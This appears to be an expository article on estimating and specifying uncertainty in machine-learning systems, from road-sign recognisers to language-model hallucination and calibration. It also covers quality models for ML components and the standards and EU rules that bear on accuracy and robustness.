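Li and colleagues show that no standard score is reliable for every unfamiliar input, but an imperfect detector can still reduce risk if developers measure its errors. Suppose 1% of 10,000 images are unfamiliar, and a detector accepts 95% of the familiar ones. If it accepts 17% of the unfamiliar ones, as EVA02-L did with NINCO, then 17 of the 9,422 accepted images are unfamiliar, or 0.18% instead of 1%. The detector also rejects 495 familiar images, about six for every unfamiliar one it rejects.

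If it instead accepts 65% of the unfamiliar images, their share among the accepted ones falls only to 0.69%. The benefit therefore depends on which kinds of unfamiliar inputs occur, and error rates measured on one kind don't apply to another.

Even very weak detectors can have some value. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors for models that predict the properties of materials. Across 264 settings, every detector that hadn't learned from labelled errors had a median AUROC within one percentage point of chance. Current detectors nevertheless closed, in the best case, 37% of the gap between abstaining at random and abstaining on exactly the right cases, though most of the unreliable predictions still passed.

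Developers should also measure how often the detector catches wrong outputs on familiar-looking inputs. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) judges a detector by whether it rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, whatever distribution the inputs come from. This avoids having to define which inputs are unfamiliar, but it can't provide error rates for conditions that the test data don't include.

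### Monitoring drift when labels are late or missing

If true labels arrive late, developers can track only the past error rate. Suppose people check 300 randomly chosen outputs each month, and the developers investigate if at least 7 are wrong. With an error rate of 1%, they would investigate by chance in about 3% of months. If the error rate rises to 3%, they would investigate in about 80% of months. But if checking takes three months, the car will have used the model for three months by the time the developers find out about the rise.

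Without labels, developers can compare the distribution of recent inputs with that of the training data. Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 1)* (2024) describes such a method, SafeML. One of its measures is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance,

$$D = \max_t \big|F_{\text{train}}(t) - F_{\text{recent}}(t)\big|$$

where $F(t)$ is the share of images in which some measured value, such as brightness, is at most $t$. If 10% of the training images but 30% of recent ones are darker than a certain level, $D$ is at least 0.2.

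Developers can detect smaller changes with larger batches. If they compare a batch of 100 independent images with the sign benchmark's 39,209 training images, the distance would exceed about 0.14 by chance 5% of the time. For a batch of 1,000, that threshold is about 0.04. Successive video frames aren't independent, so a car would need more frames to detect the same change.

Fraunhofer IESE tested SafeML on the German sign benchmark with artificial noise, blur, snow and fog. The altered images were much further from the training images than ordinary test images were, on every distance measure used. Because the damage was sudden and artificial, the test gives little evidence of how soon SafeML would detect a gradual change. A large distance also doesn't necessarily mean that the model makes more mistakes. For example, the model read the snowy sign correctly.

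Developers can learn more from unlabelled data if they know what kind of shift has occurred. Suppose only the frequencies of 30 and 80 km/h signs have changed, and the recogniser still reads 95% of each correctly, confusing the rest with the other. If 41% of its outputs are "30", the true share $s$ of 30s satisfies

$$0.95s + 0.05(1-s) = 0.41$$

which gives $s = 40\%$. If the recogniser's accuracy has also changed, this estimate will be wrong.

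Developers cannot detect pure concept drift without labels or other outside information. If the inputs keep the same distribution and only their correct outputs change, the distributions of the model's features, probabilities and answers also stay the same. For road signs, the authorities' published revisions provide outside information. Developers can compare each revision with the model's list of classes and retrain the model on the new signs. Kläs also mentions combining several models trained on data from different periods.

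## Uncertainty of language model answers

Unlike a sign recogniser, which chooses among 43 answers, a language model writes free text, and many different texts can be right. Asked when a bridge opened, it could write "1932", "In 1932" or "It opened in 1932". It is also hard to tell which questions are unseen, because the training text is so large that developers rarely know whether it already answers a question in other words. The prompt may also leave out what the user wants. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) mentions a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. Nobody could recognise this mistake from the prompt and the answer alone.

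Most research on the uncertainty of language model answers concerns hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argue that pretraining produces hallucinations, which the usual way of scoring models then rewards. A revised version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

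### Facts that appear only once

A base model, which is a language model that has only been pretrained, can learn to complete a sentence about someone's birthday only from text that states the date, because nothing else about the person reveals it. Some birthdays in new text will be missing from the training data, and a method devised by Alan Turing estimates how many. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training data are about people whose birthdays are stated only once, then about 20% of new birthday statements will be about people whose birthdays never appeared in the training data.

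A language model that imitates its training text will state birthdays about as often as the text does, even for people whose birthdays it has not learned. If it did so less often, raising the probability of these statements would lower its training loss. But it can only guess these dates, and its guesses will be wrong 364 times out of 365. If these people account for about 20% of the birthday statements in the text, about 20% of the model's birthday statements will be false.

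The theorem makes this precise. With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate satisfies

$$\text{err} \ge s - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $s$ is the share of training statements that occur only once, $|E|$ is the number of wrong answers to each question (364 for birthdays) and $N$ is the number of training statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures one kind of miscalibration. It takes the statements whose probability under the model is above $1/|E|$ and compares their total probability under the model with their total probability in real text. With $s = 20\%$, 100 million statements and $\delta = 0$, the error rate is at least 18%. With 10,000 statements, the correction terms exceed 20%, so the bound is useless because it falls below zero.

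The proof uses a yes-or-no task where a classifier separates true statements from random false ones. Any language model can serve as the classifier if statements it gives a probability above $1/|E|$ count as true. Kalai and colleagues show that the model's error rate when writing text is at least twice its error rate on this task, minus small corrections. This bound also covers errors with other causes. For example, a model that predicts each word from only the previous two can't determine whether "out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", even if the sentence began with "She".

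*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gave an earlier version of the argument, without prompts or the option of answering "I don't know".

### Premises and objections

The theorem assumes that each correct answer is random and unrelated to the others. Birthdays fit this assumption well, but people can often infer other facts, such as someone's native language from where they grew up. The theorem also assumes that the training data contain no errors, that each fact has only one wording, and that users ask the same mix of questions as the training data. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the last three assumptions fail.

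The most important assumption is that $\delta$ is small. This is plausible for base models, but developers need not keep $\delta$ small in later training. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise reply "I don't know". It would never hallucinate, but it would be a poor model of ordinary text. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Why language models hallucinate*, therefore rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

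In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns tested the relationship in simulations. The hallucination rate rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved its hallucinations, which the theorem allows.

Language models have often invented references, even though the titles of books and articles usually appear in many places, so facts that appear only once in the training data can't explain every hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) offers a different explanation, limited memory. A model that can't store every fact exactly must accept some false statements or reject some true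 ones, whatever decision rule it uses.

Calibration can cause errors here because $\delta$ concerns how often a model writes certain statements, not how well it can judge whether they are true. Calibrated judgements of truth would help avoid errors. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) derives a bound for a system that asserts a claim only if its calibrated probability of being true is high enough. If half of all candidate claims are true and the threshold is 90%, the system asserts at most one false claim for every nine true ones, but it may assert very few claims.

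### Scoring that rewards guessing

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks undermine this by rewarding guesses. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability $p$ of being right then earns $p$ points on average, so even an unlikely guess scores better on average than abstaining. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

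Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The right-hand column shows the scores after deducting one point for each wrong answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Points per 100 questions, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gives more than three times as many wrong answers. When prompted to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy without this prompt therefore came from abstaining, not from having learned fewer facts.

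As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, the expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p > t$. For $t = 75\%$ the penalty is 3 points, and an answer with a 60% chance of being right would lose 0.6 points on average.

They tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if its two answers were inconsistent. This lowered Gemini's accuracy from 71% to 61% but raised its score with a one-point penalty from 0.43 to 0.52. A ranking by accuracy would have counted the more reliable version as worse. When the question stated the scoring rule, comparing two answers improved the scores of all four models, with or without a penalty. (Without a penalty, the models used the comparison to pick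 the better answer instead of abstaining.)

Kalai and colleagues show that common scores favour guessing, but the experiment doesn't measure how much those scores have shaped models in training. They also concede that real users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers, so a model that behaves well when given an explicit penalty may not do so on ordinary questions. Web search makes some guesses unnecessary, but when a search finds nothing, the usual scoring still rewards guessing.

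### From token probabilities to semantic entropy

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each a probability based on the text before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of a whole answer:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \prod_{i} P(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})$$

Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability that the model produces that exact wording, which can differ greatly from the probability that the answer is right. Suppose the model gives 45% to "1932", 35% to "In 1932" and 15% to "It opened in 1932". No single wording reaches 50%, but together they give the year a probability of 95%. The probability of an exact wording also tends to fall as answers get longer. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 99%, the whole answer has a probability of only 37%, even if every alternative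 would have meant the same. Many commercial models also don't provide token probabilities.

An alternative that works with any model is to ask it for a percentage showing how likely its answer is to be right. In one variant, the model lists several candidate answers and "none of the above", with probabilities that add up to 100%. But Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, warn that stated confidence may reflect a learned communication style more than the chance of being right.

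One can also ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and see how often the answers agree. Since the same answer can come in different words, a program has to compare meanings. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024, does this in three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same prompt.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, according to a second language model trained to judge this.
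3. Calculate the entropy of the groups' shares.

Suppose seven of ten answers say that the bridge opened in 1932, two say 1934 and one says 1928. The semantic entropy is

$$-0.7\log_2 0.7 - 0.2\log_2 0.2 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.36 + 0.46 + 0.33 \approx 1.16 \text{ bits}$$

It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same and 3.32 bits if they all meant something different. Without the grouping, ten wordings of a single date could also give 3.32 bits. (This version counts the answers. If token probabilities are available, one can weight the groups by them instead.)

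Ten samples give only a rough estimate, because an answer the model gives 10% of the time will be missing from 35% of sets of ten. The method also takes a lot of computation. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) points out that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers, and ten answers form 45 pairs.

A probe avoids the repeated sampling by predicting semantic entropy from a single run of the model on a new question. In *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), the probe is a linear function $w^\top h + b$ of the model's internal activations $h$, fitted to the semantic entropy calculated for many questions. This requires access to the activations, and because the probe is trained on measured semantic entropy, it also has that measure's weaknesses.

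### The same false answer every time

If a model gives the same false answer ten times, its semantic entropy is zero, just as if it had given the right answer ten times. This can happen when the training data repeat a popular misconception, or when the model handles some kind of question badly. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for detecting hallucinations, interprets low semantic entropy as a sign that an answer is grounded in fact, but it shows only that the model's answers are consistent.

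Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates, which semantic entropy would flag. When they asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", the model always answered 2 or 3, although there is only one. The entropy of answers that fall into two groups can't exceed 1 bit, so these ten wrong answers would look more reliable than the answers about the bridge, most of which may be right.

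Sampling more answers from the same model doesn't help detect errors it makes consistently. Comparing its answers with another model's might, and Wang and Zhang cite work in which even a weaker second model provided useful information. But the second model may have learned the same mistakes from similar data. A probe trained on whether answers were right, instead of on their entropy, could also detect consistent errors, but only if people label enough of them and new errors produce similar internal states in the model.

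### Comparisons of the estimates

Wang and Zhang compared 24 methods that need only a model's text output. They used Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, with 500 questions from each data set. The table shows averages over the four models and three sets of questions with free-text answers: trivia, questions that combine several facts, and conversations about a passage. AUROC is the probability that a random right answer gets a higher confidence score than a random wrong one, and ECE is the expected calibration error.

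| Method | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, asked once | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| Probabilities for several candidates, asked once | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| Stated confidence, combined over five samples | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| Probabilities for several candidates, combined over five samples | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| SelfCheckGPT, which checks whether five samples support the answer | 0.78 | 0.15 |

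Asking the model repeatedly helped more than any rewording of the question about confidence. Semantic entropy did worse than the best uses of stated confidence, although five samples are few for estimating it. Its calibration error is also less comparable, because entropy must first be converted into a probability.

Individual results differ widely from the averages. On questions that combine several facts, Qwen3-4B was right 26% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.64 when asked once, so it must have stated about 90% confidence on average. On conversations about a passage, GPT-5-mini was right about 96% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.01. Combining five samples raised its calibration error to 0.11, because occasional differences between samples lowered its confidence in answers that were nearly all right.

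Methods that combine several signals also did well. One of them, DiNCo, compares a model's stated confidence in an answer with its confidence in contradictory answers. If the model, asked about each answer separately, gives 90% to 1932 and 80% to 1934, DiNCo reduces the 90% to $0.9/1.7 \approx 53\%$. It then averages this with the agreement between sampled answers.

### Calibration before and after post-training

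Base models are often well calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested whether this holds for the meaning of answers rather than their exact wording. If a calibrated model gives answers with the same meaning in seven of ten samples, that answer should be right about 70% of the time. Nearly all the base models tested, including some with fewer than a billion parameters, were calibrated in this sense when they answered immediately.

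Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, can worsen this calibration. In multiple-choice results OpenAI published in 2023, GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes the problem to developers optimising accuracy without measuring calibration. It also reports that assistants are more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it.

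Step-by-step reasoning can make a model's answers poorly calibrated even without post-training. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, base models that reasoned before answering mathematics questions became underconfident. Assistants that did so were underconfident on one set of questions and overconfident on another. The proposed explanation is that a model's answers are calibrated only if it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up with each answer, which is much harder when the answer depends on a long calculation.

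*ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked finished frontier models for their confidence on multiple-choice questions and found large differences between them. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score (0.103) and was consistently underconfident. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score (0.367). Two models did better than the human tester. Newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) examined models answering questions as agents. GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the ordinary version of the task and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. These tests covered only finished models, so they can't show how much of the overconfidence came from post-training.

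Open mathematical problems are an unusually clean test of unseen questions, because no published solution can have been in the training data. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega et al., 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra selected 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. An audit removed 13, and the model attempted the other 87. Its estimates distinguished successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.714, which makes them useful for deciding which problems to try first. The test was demanding because it excluded every conjecture that the model thought it had less than a 50% chance of settling.

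### Detecting ambiguous prompts

Semantic entropy doesn't show whether a model's answers vary because the model is unsure or because the prompt is ambiguous. Vashurin and colleagues' specification term is meant to separate these two causes by measuring how much the answers vary between possible clarifications of the prompt.

On 1,141 general knowledge questions with several readings and 830 with only one, this term was clearly better than ordinary uncertainty at telling the two kinds apart, but it scored at most 0.67. Even at that score, a third of the comparisons between an ambiguous and a clear question rank the clear one as more ambiguous. A system that relied on this score would therefore often ask for clarification needlessly or fail to ask when it should.

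The specification term's advantage over ordinary total uncertainty was smaller for passages with key information removed. When Vashurin and colleagues converted such passages to speech, the specification term scored 0.77 at identifying the incomplete recordings, compared with 0.74 for total uncertainty.

Ordinary uncertainty scored 0.77 to 0.84 at finding wrong answers to the 830 clear questions, while the specification term scored only 0.53 to 0.72. GPT-5.6 Luna, a much stronger model than the small open models that answered the questions, wrote the clarifications, so a system that has to write its own clarifications may get worse results.

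### Uncertainty over an agent's many steps

An agent may search the web, edit files and run programs before it finishes a task, and a mistake at any step can spoil the result. Suppose each of 50 steps has a 1% chance of a mistake. If mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39\%$. If they all have the same cause, such as a misread instruction, the chance could be as low as 1%. If they never occur together, it is 50%. Accurate error rates for single steps are therefore not enough to calculate the risk for the whole task. An agent may also notice and correct a mistake, for example when a program it wrote fails a test.

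Entropy has a similar problem. The entropy of a whole run is the sum of the entropies of its steps, each given the steps before it:

$$H(S_1, \ldots, S_n) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} H(S_t \mid S_1, \ldots, S_{t-1})$$

This sum can overstate uncertainty about the result. If an agent is equally likely to use either of two search queries and both lead to the same correct answer, the run has 1 bit of entropy but the answer has none. The sum can also understate uncertainty if the agent confidently assumes something false at the start, because every later step may follow from that assumption with little entropy.

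Asking the agent for its confidence at the end may not reveal such problems. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, GPT-5.6-sol reported at least 90% confidence in nearly all its answers, whether or not the evidence was buried. The calibration failures with step-by-step reasoning are another reason for caution, because an agent's result depends on search results and program outputs that don't exist when it starts.

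Developers can instead treat the whole run as a single output. They could run the agent several times and compare the final results, but ten runs of an hour-long task take ten hours of computation, and the runs can all make the same mistake. They could also count failures on completed tasks with known outcomes. By the rule of three, 300 independent successes with no failures support a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence, but only for tasks from the same source and an agent that hasn't changed since.

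## Uncertainty in quality requirements

A requirement that every output be correct can work for a tax program, but it is of little use to a carmaker ordering a sign recogniser. The best network of 2011 misread 0.54% of the benchmark's test images (about 68 of 12,630), so it would have failed this requirement. Even a perfect test result wouldn't show that a network met it, because no rule gives the correct output for every unseen image.

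The draft second edition of ISO/IEC 25059, an international standard for the quality of AI systems, treats "functional correctness" as a matter of degree. A note in *prEN ISO/IEC 25059*, CEN's European version of the draft, states that AI systems "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances".

Engineers can replace the single requirement with several that a test can check. For a sign recogniser, they might be:

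| Requirement on | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | The 43 sign classes on German public roads, seen from a passenger car by day or night, in dry weather or rain |
| Data | At least 600 test images taken in rain, and no physical sign in both the training and the test set |
| Error rate | At most 1% of accepted outputs are wrong, at 95% confidence |
| Acceptance | The system accepts at least 90% of in-scope images |
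| Uncertainty estimate | In no weather condition is the error rate clearly higher than the estimate |

The system either accepts an output and uses it, or abstains. A limit on errors needs to be paired with a minimum acceptance rate, because a recogniser that always abstains makes no errors. Both also need the stated scope to determine which images belong in the test.

*Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (2026) reports that developers still mostly test properties of the model and neglect requirements that come from the system around it. The 1% limit on errors should therefore depend on what the car can tolerate. If a comparison with a digital map catches 99% of misreadings, a 1% error rate leaves one uncorrected misreading in 10,000 accepted signs, and safety engineers can judge whether that is rare enough.

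### A quality model for purchase orders

Fujitsu's accounting centre receives purchase order requests as semi-structured text and sorts each into one of three categories. People used to do this, and now a model trained on their past decisions does it. A monitoring system looks for wrong categories, and a correction engine corrects them using rules written by experts. When there are too many failures, Fujitsu retrains the model. The goal is to save money while staying about as accurate as people.

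For this system, Siebert and colleagues built a quality model, a structured list of the properties that matter and ways to measure them. It covers the model, the data, the surrounding system, the infrastructure and the environment. Four of its entries concern inputs that differ from the examples.

| Property | Meaning | Suggested measures |
|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | How well the data represent the statistical population | Statistical tests, such as a two-sample t-test |
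| Scope compliance | How far the use of the component respects its intended scope | Value ranges, novelty detection metrics |
| Effectiveness of output supervision | How well the monitor detects wrong outputs | Rates of false alarms and missed errors |
| Effectiveness of scope supervision | How well the monitor detects changes of context | Number of out-of-scope cases |

Some of these measures don't fully capture the properties they stand for. A t-test compares only averages. If half of the training orders are for €100 and half for €900, while all new orders are for €500, the averages agree and the test finds no difference, although the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the two sets would be 0.5. A count of zero out-of-scope cases could mean that there were none or that the monitor missed them all. To tell which, developers would have to test the monitor on orders they know are out of scope.

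For output supervision, the monitor's rates of missed errors and false alarms both matter. Suppose the model puts 500 of 10,000 orders in the wrong category, and the monitor catches 80% of these but also flags 10% of the correct ones. If the correction engine fixes every wrong order it receives, only 100 of the original errors remain, or 1% of all orders instead of 5%. But the engine also receives 950 correct orders, and its rules may change some of them to a wrong category.

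*Construction of a quality model for machine learning systems* (Siebert, Joeckel and colleagues, 2021), a longer version of the work, adds thresholds that a model must meet. In one example, a decision tree must reach an F-score of at least 90%, with a target of 95%. The F-score combines the share of orders put in a category that belong there with the share of orders belonging there that the model found. The tree may also have at most 20 nodes and a depth of at most 5, so that people can understand it. One candidate with a score of 97% fails because it has 300 nodes, while a tree with a score of 95% and 20 nodes passes.

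These pass marks apply to the measured value and don't include a confidence level. An accuracy of 95% could come from 5 errors in 100 orders or from 500 in 10,000. At 95% confidence, the true error rate is below about 10.2% in the first case and about 5.4% in the second. A team that tests on few orders is therefore more likely to pass by luck.

Siebert and colleagues also report that Fujitsu surveyed six practitioners about the quality model. The practitioners already knew and used 77% of its 22 properties. Of 34 measures, they used 45% and wanted to use another 28%, while technical difficulty or cost kept them from using 15%. The answers suggest that the list makes sense to developers, but a survey of six people at one company can't show that systems built with it work better.

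### A test that passes, and its rainy images

Suppose developers test the sign recogniser on 10,000 independent in-scope images that they did not use to train it or to decide when it should abstain. The system accepts 9,300 images and misreads 70 of those it accepts.

The acceptance rate is 93%, with a lower bound of about 92.6% at 95% confidence, so the system meets the 90% requirement. The observed error rate among accepted images is 70/9,300, or 0.75%. The binomial formula for test bounds gives an upper bound of about 0.92%, so the system also meets the 1% requirement. With 80 errors, the observed rate would have been 0.86%, but the system would have failed because the upper bound would have been just over 1%.

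The recogniser misread 12 of the 600 accepted images that show signs in rain, an error rate of 2% with an upper bound of about 3.2%. It misread 58 of the other 8,700 images, or 0.67%. If the true error rate in rain were 1%, a test would produce 12 or more errors in 600 images only about 2% of the time, so the higher rate is unlikely to be due to chance. However, developers who check 20 subgroups should expect a result this extreme in at least one of them about a third of the time, even if nothing is wrong. They should therefore decide in advance which subgroups to check, or confirm a suspicious result on new images.

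The overall bound holds only for the mix of weather in the test, where about 6% of the accepted images show rain. If that share rises to 25%, the average error rate reaches 1%, and with a share of 40% it reaches 1.2%. A driver in a wet region could therefore have a recogniser that violates the requirement, even though it passed the test and nobody has changed it.

A separate limit of 1% for rain could address this, but checking it requires enough rainy images. Suppose the developers make the system more cautious, so that it accepts only 400 rainy images and misreads 2 of them. The observed error rate is then 0.5%, but the upper bound is 1.6%. With 2 errors, the developers would need about 630 accepted rainy images to support a rate below 1%.

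### The price of abstaining

The next table shows what different limits on the estimated uncertainty might do to the same 10,000 images.

| Limit on estimated uncertainty | Accepted | Errors among accepted | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 250 | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Loose | 9,300 | 70 | 0.75% | 0.92% |
| Strict | 8,500 | 30 | 0.35% | 0.48% |
| Very strict | 5,000 | 4 | 0.08% | 0.18% |

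Only the loose limit meets both requirements. It rejects 700 images, of which the recogniser would have misread 180 and read 520 correctly. Rejecting 700 images at random would have avoided only about 18 errors. The uncertainty estimate is useful because it concentrates the errors among the rejected images.

The developers have to choose the limit on other data, just as when they choose between models.

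Developers could also reject every image taken in rain. The error rate among the remaining 8,700 images would be well below the limit, but the acceptance rate would drop to 87%, which is below the required minimum. This minimum keeps developers from meeting the error limit by rejecting all the difficult cases.

The best limit depends on the costs. If a misreading costs $c_e$, abstaining costs $c_a$ and the estimated probability of an error is $u$, accepting is cheaper on average when

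$$u < \frac{c_a}{c_e}$$

If a misreading is 100 times as bad as abstaining, the system should accept outputs with an uncertainty $u$ below 1%. This rule works only if $u$ is accurate for each image. It is also stricter than a 1% limit on the average error probability of accepted images. If 80% of all images have an error probability of 0.5% and another 10% have one of 5%, a system that accepts both groups has an average of exactly 1%, even though the error probability in the second group is five times as high.

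Abstaining can also be unsafe. If the car ignores an unclear 80 km/h sign and keeps to the previous limit of 120, the result is the same as if it had misread the sign as 120. If it assumes the lowest plausible limit instead, it may brake to 30 on a motorway. The requirement therefore has to specify what the car does after abstaining, and engineers have to test that behaviour. They should also check whether abstentions cluster, because abstaining on every sign during a rainy hour is very different from abstaining on one sign in fourteen.

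### Requirements on the estimate itself

If a system makes decisions based on estimated uncertainty, the estimate needs its own requirements. Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2022) argue in *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* that developers need estimators whose properties match the particular use, because standard techniques have different strengths and weaknesses.

DIN (2024), the German standards institute, published DIN SPEC 92005, a free document on the subject. It is a publicly available specification, which requires less agreement among interested parties than a full standard. According to DIN, its requirements and recommendations fall under twelve headings. The table gives an example for eight of them, applied to the sign recogniser.

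| Heading in DIN SPEC 92005 | What it could mean for a sign recogniser |
|---|---|
| Situation awareness | The estimate rises when the rain sensor reports rain, instead of staying at one average |
| Sources | The estimate covers poor images and use outside Germany as well as the model's own limits |
| Separation of concerns | A separate program estimates the uncertainty, so engineers can check it without retraining the recogniser |
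| Agnosticism | The method still works if the developers replace the network with a different type of model |
| Statistical confidence | The system reports "at most 2.3%, at 95% confidence" instead of "1%" |
| Calibration | Among outputs with a stated uncertainty of 2%, about 2% are wrong |
| Overconfidence | The error rate is not higher than the stated uncertainty |
| System integration | The estimate reaches the software that controls speed in time and in a form it can use |

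The requirements of statistical confidence and calibration conflict. For a leaf with an observed error rate of 1%, an uncertainty wrapper may report 2.3% to avoid underestimating the true rate, and a test of calibration would count the difference as an error. For safety, it makes sense to treat overconfidence separately and limit it more strictly, because underestimating uncertainty lets the car act on unreliable outputs, whereas overestimating it causes some unnecessary abstentions.

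The rainy images can be used to test for overconfidence. Suppose the system gave the 600 accepted ones an average uncertainty of 0.9%. That implies 5.4 expected errors, and if the estimates were right, 12 or more would occur only about 1% of the time. The recogniser is therefore worse in rain and overconfident there. If the estimates had averaged 2%, they would have been accurate, and a stricter limit on uncertainty would have rejected more of these images.

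An annex applies the document's ideas to drone landing and traffic sign recognition. The traffic sign example uses an uncertainty wrapper with a decision tree. Michael Kläs, who helped invent wrappers, was deputy chairman of the group that wrote the document, according to Fraunhofer IESE's *DIN SPEC 92005*. His role may be why several of the document's headings fit wrappers so well. A deep ensemble gives different estimates in different situations, but it doesn't separate estimation from recognition, and its estimates have no confidence level.

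### International standards and EU law

ISO/IEC TS 25223 is a proposed international document on the same subject. BSI's *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems* outlines nearly the same chapters as the German document. The rationale is that training data often can't represent the whole intended domain of use, so situations will occur that development didn't cover well enough. ISO/IEC registered the project in August 2024, and its public listing shows no later stage.

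The second edition of ISO/IEC 25059 is further along. Voting on the draft closed on 12 March 2026, and ISO still lists it as a draft that will replace the 2023 edition. It defines robustness as the degree to which a system can maintain its functional correctness "under any circumstances". Developers can't test every circumstance, so they have to say which ones they mean. Intervenability is the degree to which an operator can step in early enough to prevent harm. Siebert and colleagues had already found scope compliance hard to place in the older standard for ordinary software. None of the qualities in the draft's product model is called scope compliance, uncertainty or calibration, so a team that uses the model as a checklist should add these three itself.

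ISO/IEC TS 22440 deals with functional safety. BSI describes the series as covering AI inside a safety function, conventional technology that keeps an AI system safe, and AI used to develop safety functions. A speed limiter that overrules an implausible sign reading would be an example of the second. According to ISO/IEC, the part with examples of application was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

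In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and providers must state the accuracy and how they measured it in the instructions for use. Article 13 adds that the instructions must mention known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect the accuracy. The Act sets no error rate. A provider of a system with results like the recogniser's would have to report the problem in rain as well as the average. (The Act leaves cars mostly to the EU's separate rules for vehicle approval, so these articles wouldn't apply directly to a sign recogniser.)

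European standards are supposed to make these duties concrete. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* explains that the European Commission requested standards on accuracy and robustness as separate items, and that companies are to gain a presumption of conformity from them. This means authorities assume that a system that follows the standard also meets the corresponding legal duty. The planned accuracy standard, prEN 18229-4, is not specific to any sector, according to CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, so it is unlikely to contain an error rate for any one product. The German project for it began only on 4 August 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*.

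The EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems, partly because companies needed these standards first. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

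### From a test result to a safety argument

A passed test doesn't show by itself that a system is safe. Safety engineers combine it with other evidence in an assurance argument, a structured document that links a claim such as "the recogniser is acceptably safe" to evidence and assumptions. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, describe the main claim as a contract. If an input $i$ satisfies the assumptions $A$ about the surroundings, the output of the model $M$ must satisfy the guarantees $G$. Since no realistic model always does so, they require it only with a certain probability:

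$$P\big(G(i, M(i)) \mid A(i)\big) \ge AC$$

where $AC$ is the acceptance criterion. For the sign recogniser, $A$ is the stated scope and $G$ says that an accepted output names the right sign, so $AC$ is 99%.

Their approach follows ISO 21448, a road vehicle standard that covers hazards in systems without any fault. For example, a recogniser with no software bug or broken part can still misread a snowy sign because snow triggers a weakness in it. Under the standard, engineers try to find as many of these triggering conditions as possible before the car encounters them on the road.

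Burton and Herd divide the argument into five further claims. The table gives examples of evidence for the sign recogniser.

| Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The safety requirements are complete and fit the surroundings | A description of the scope and a list of known triggering conditions |
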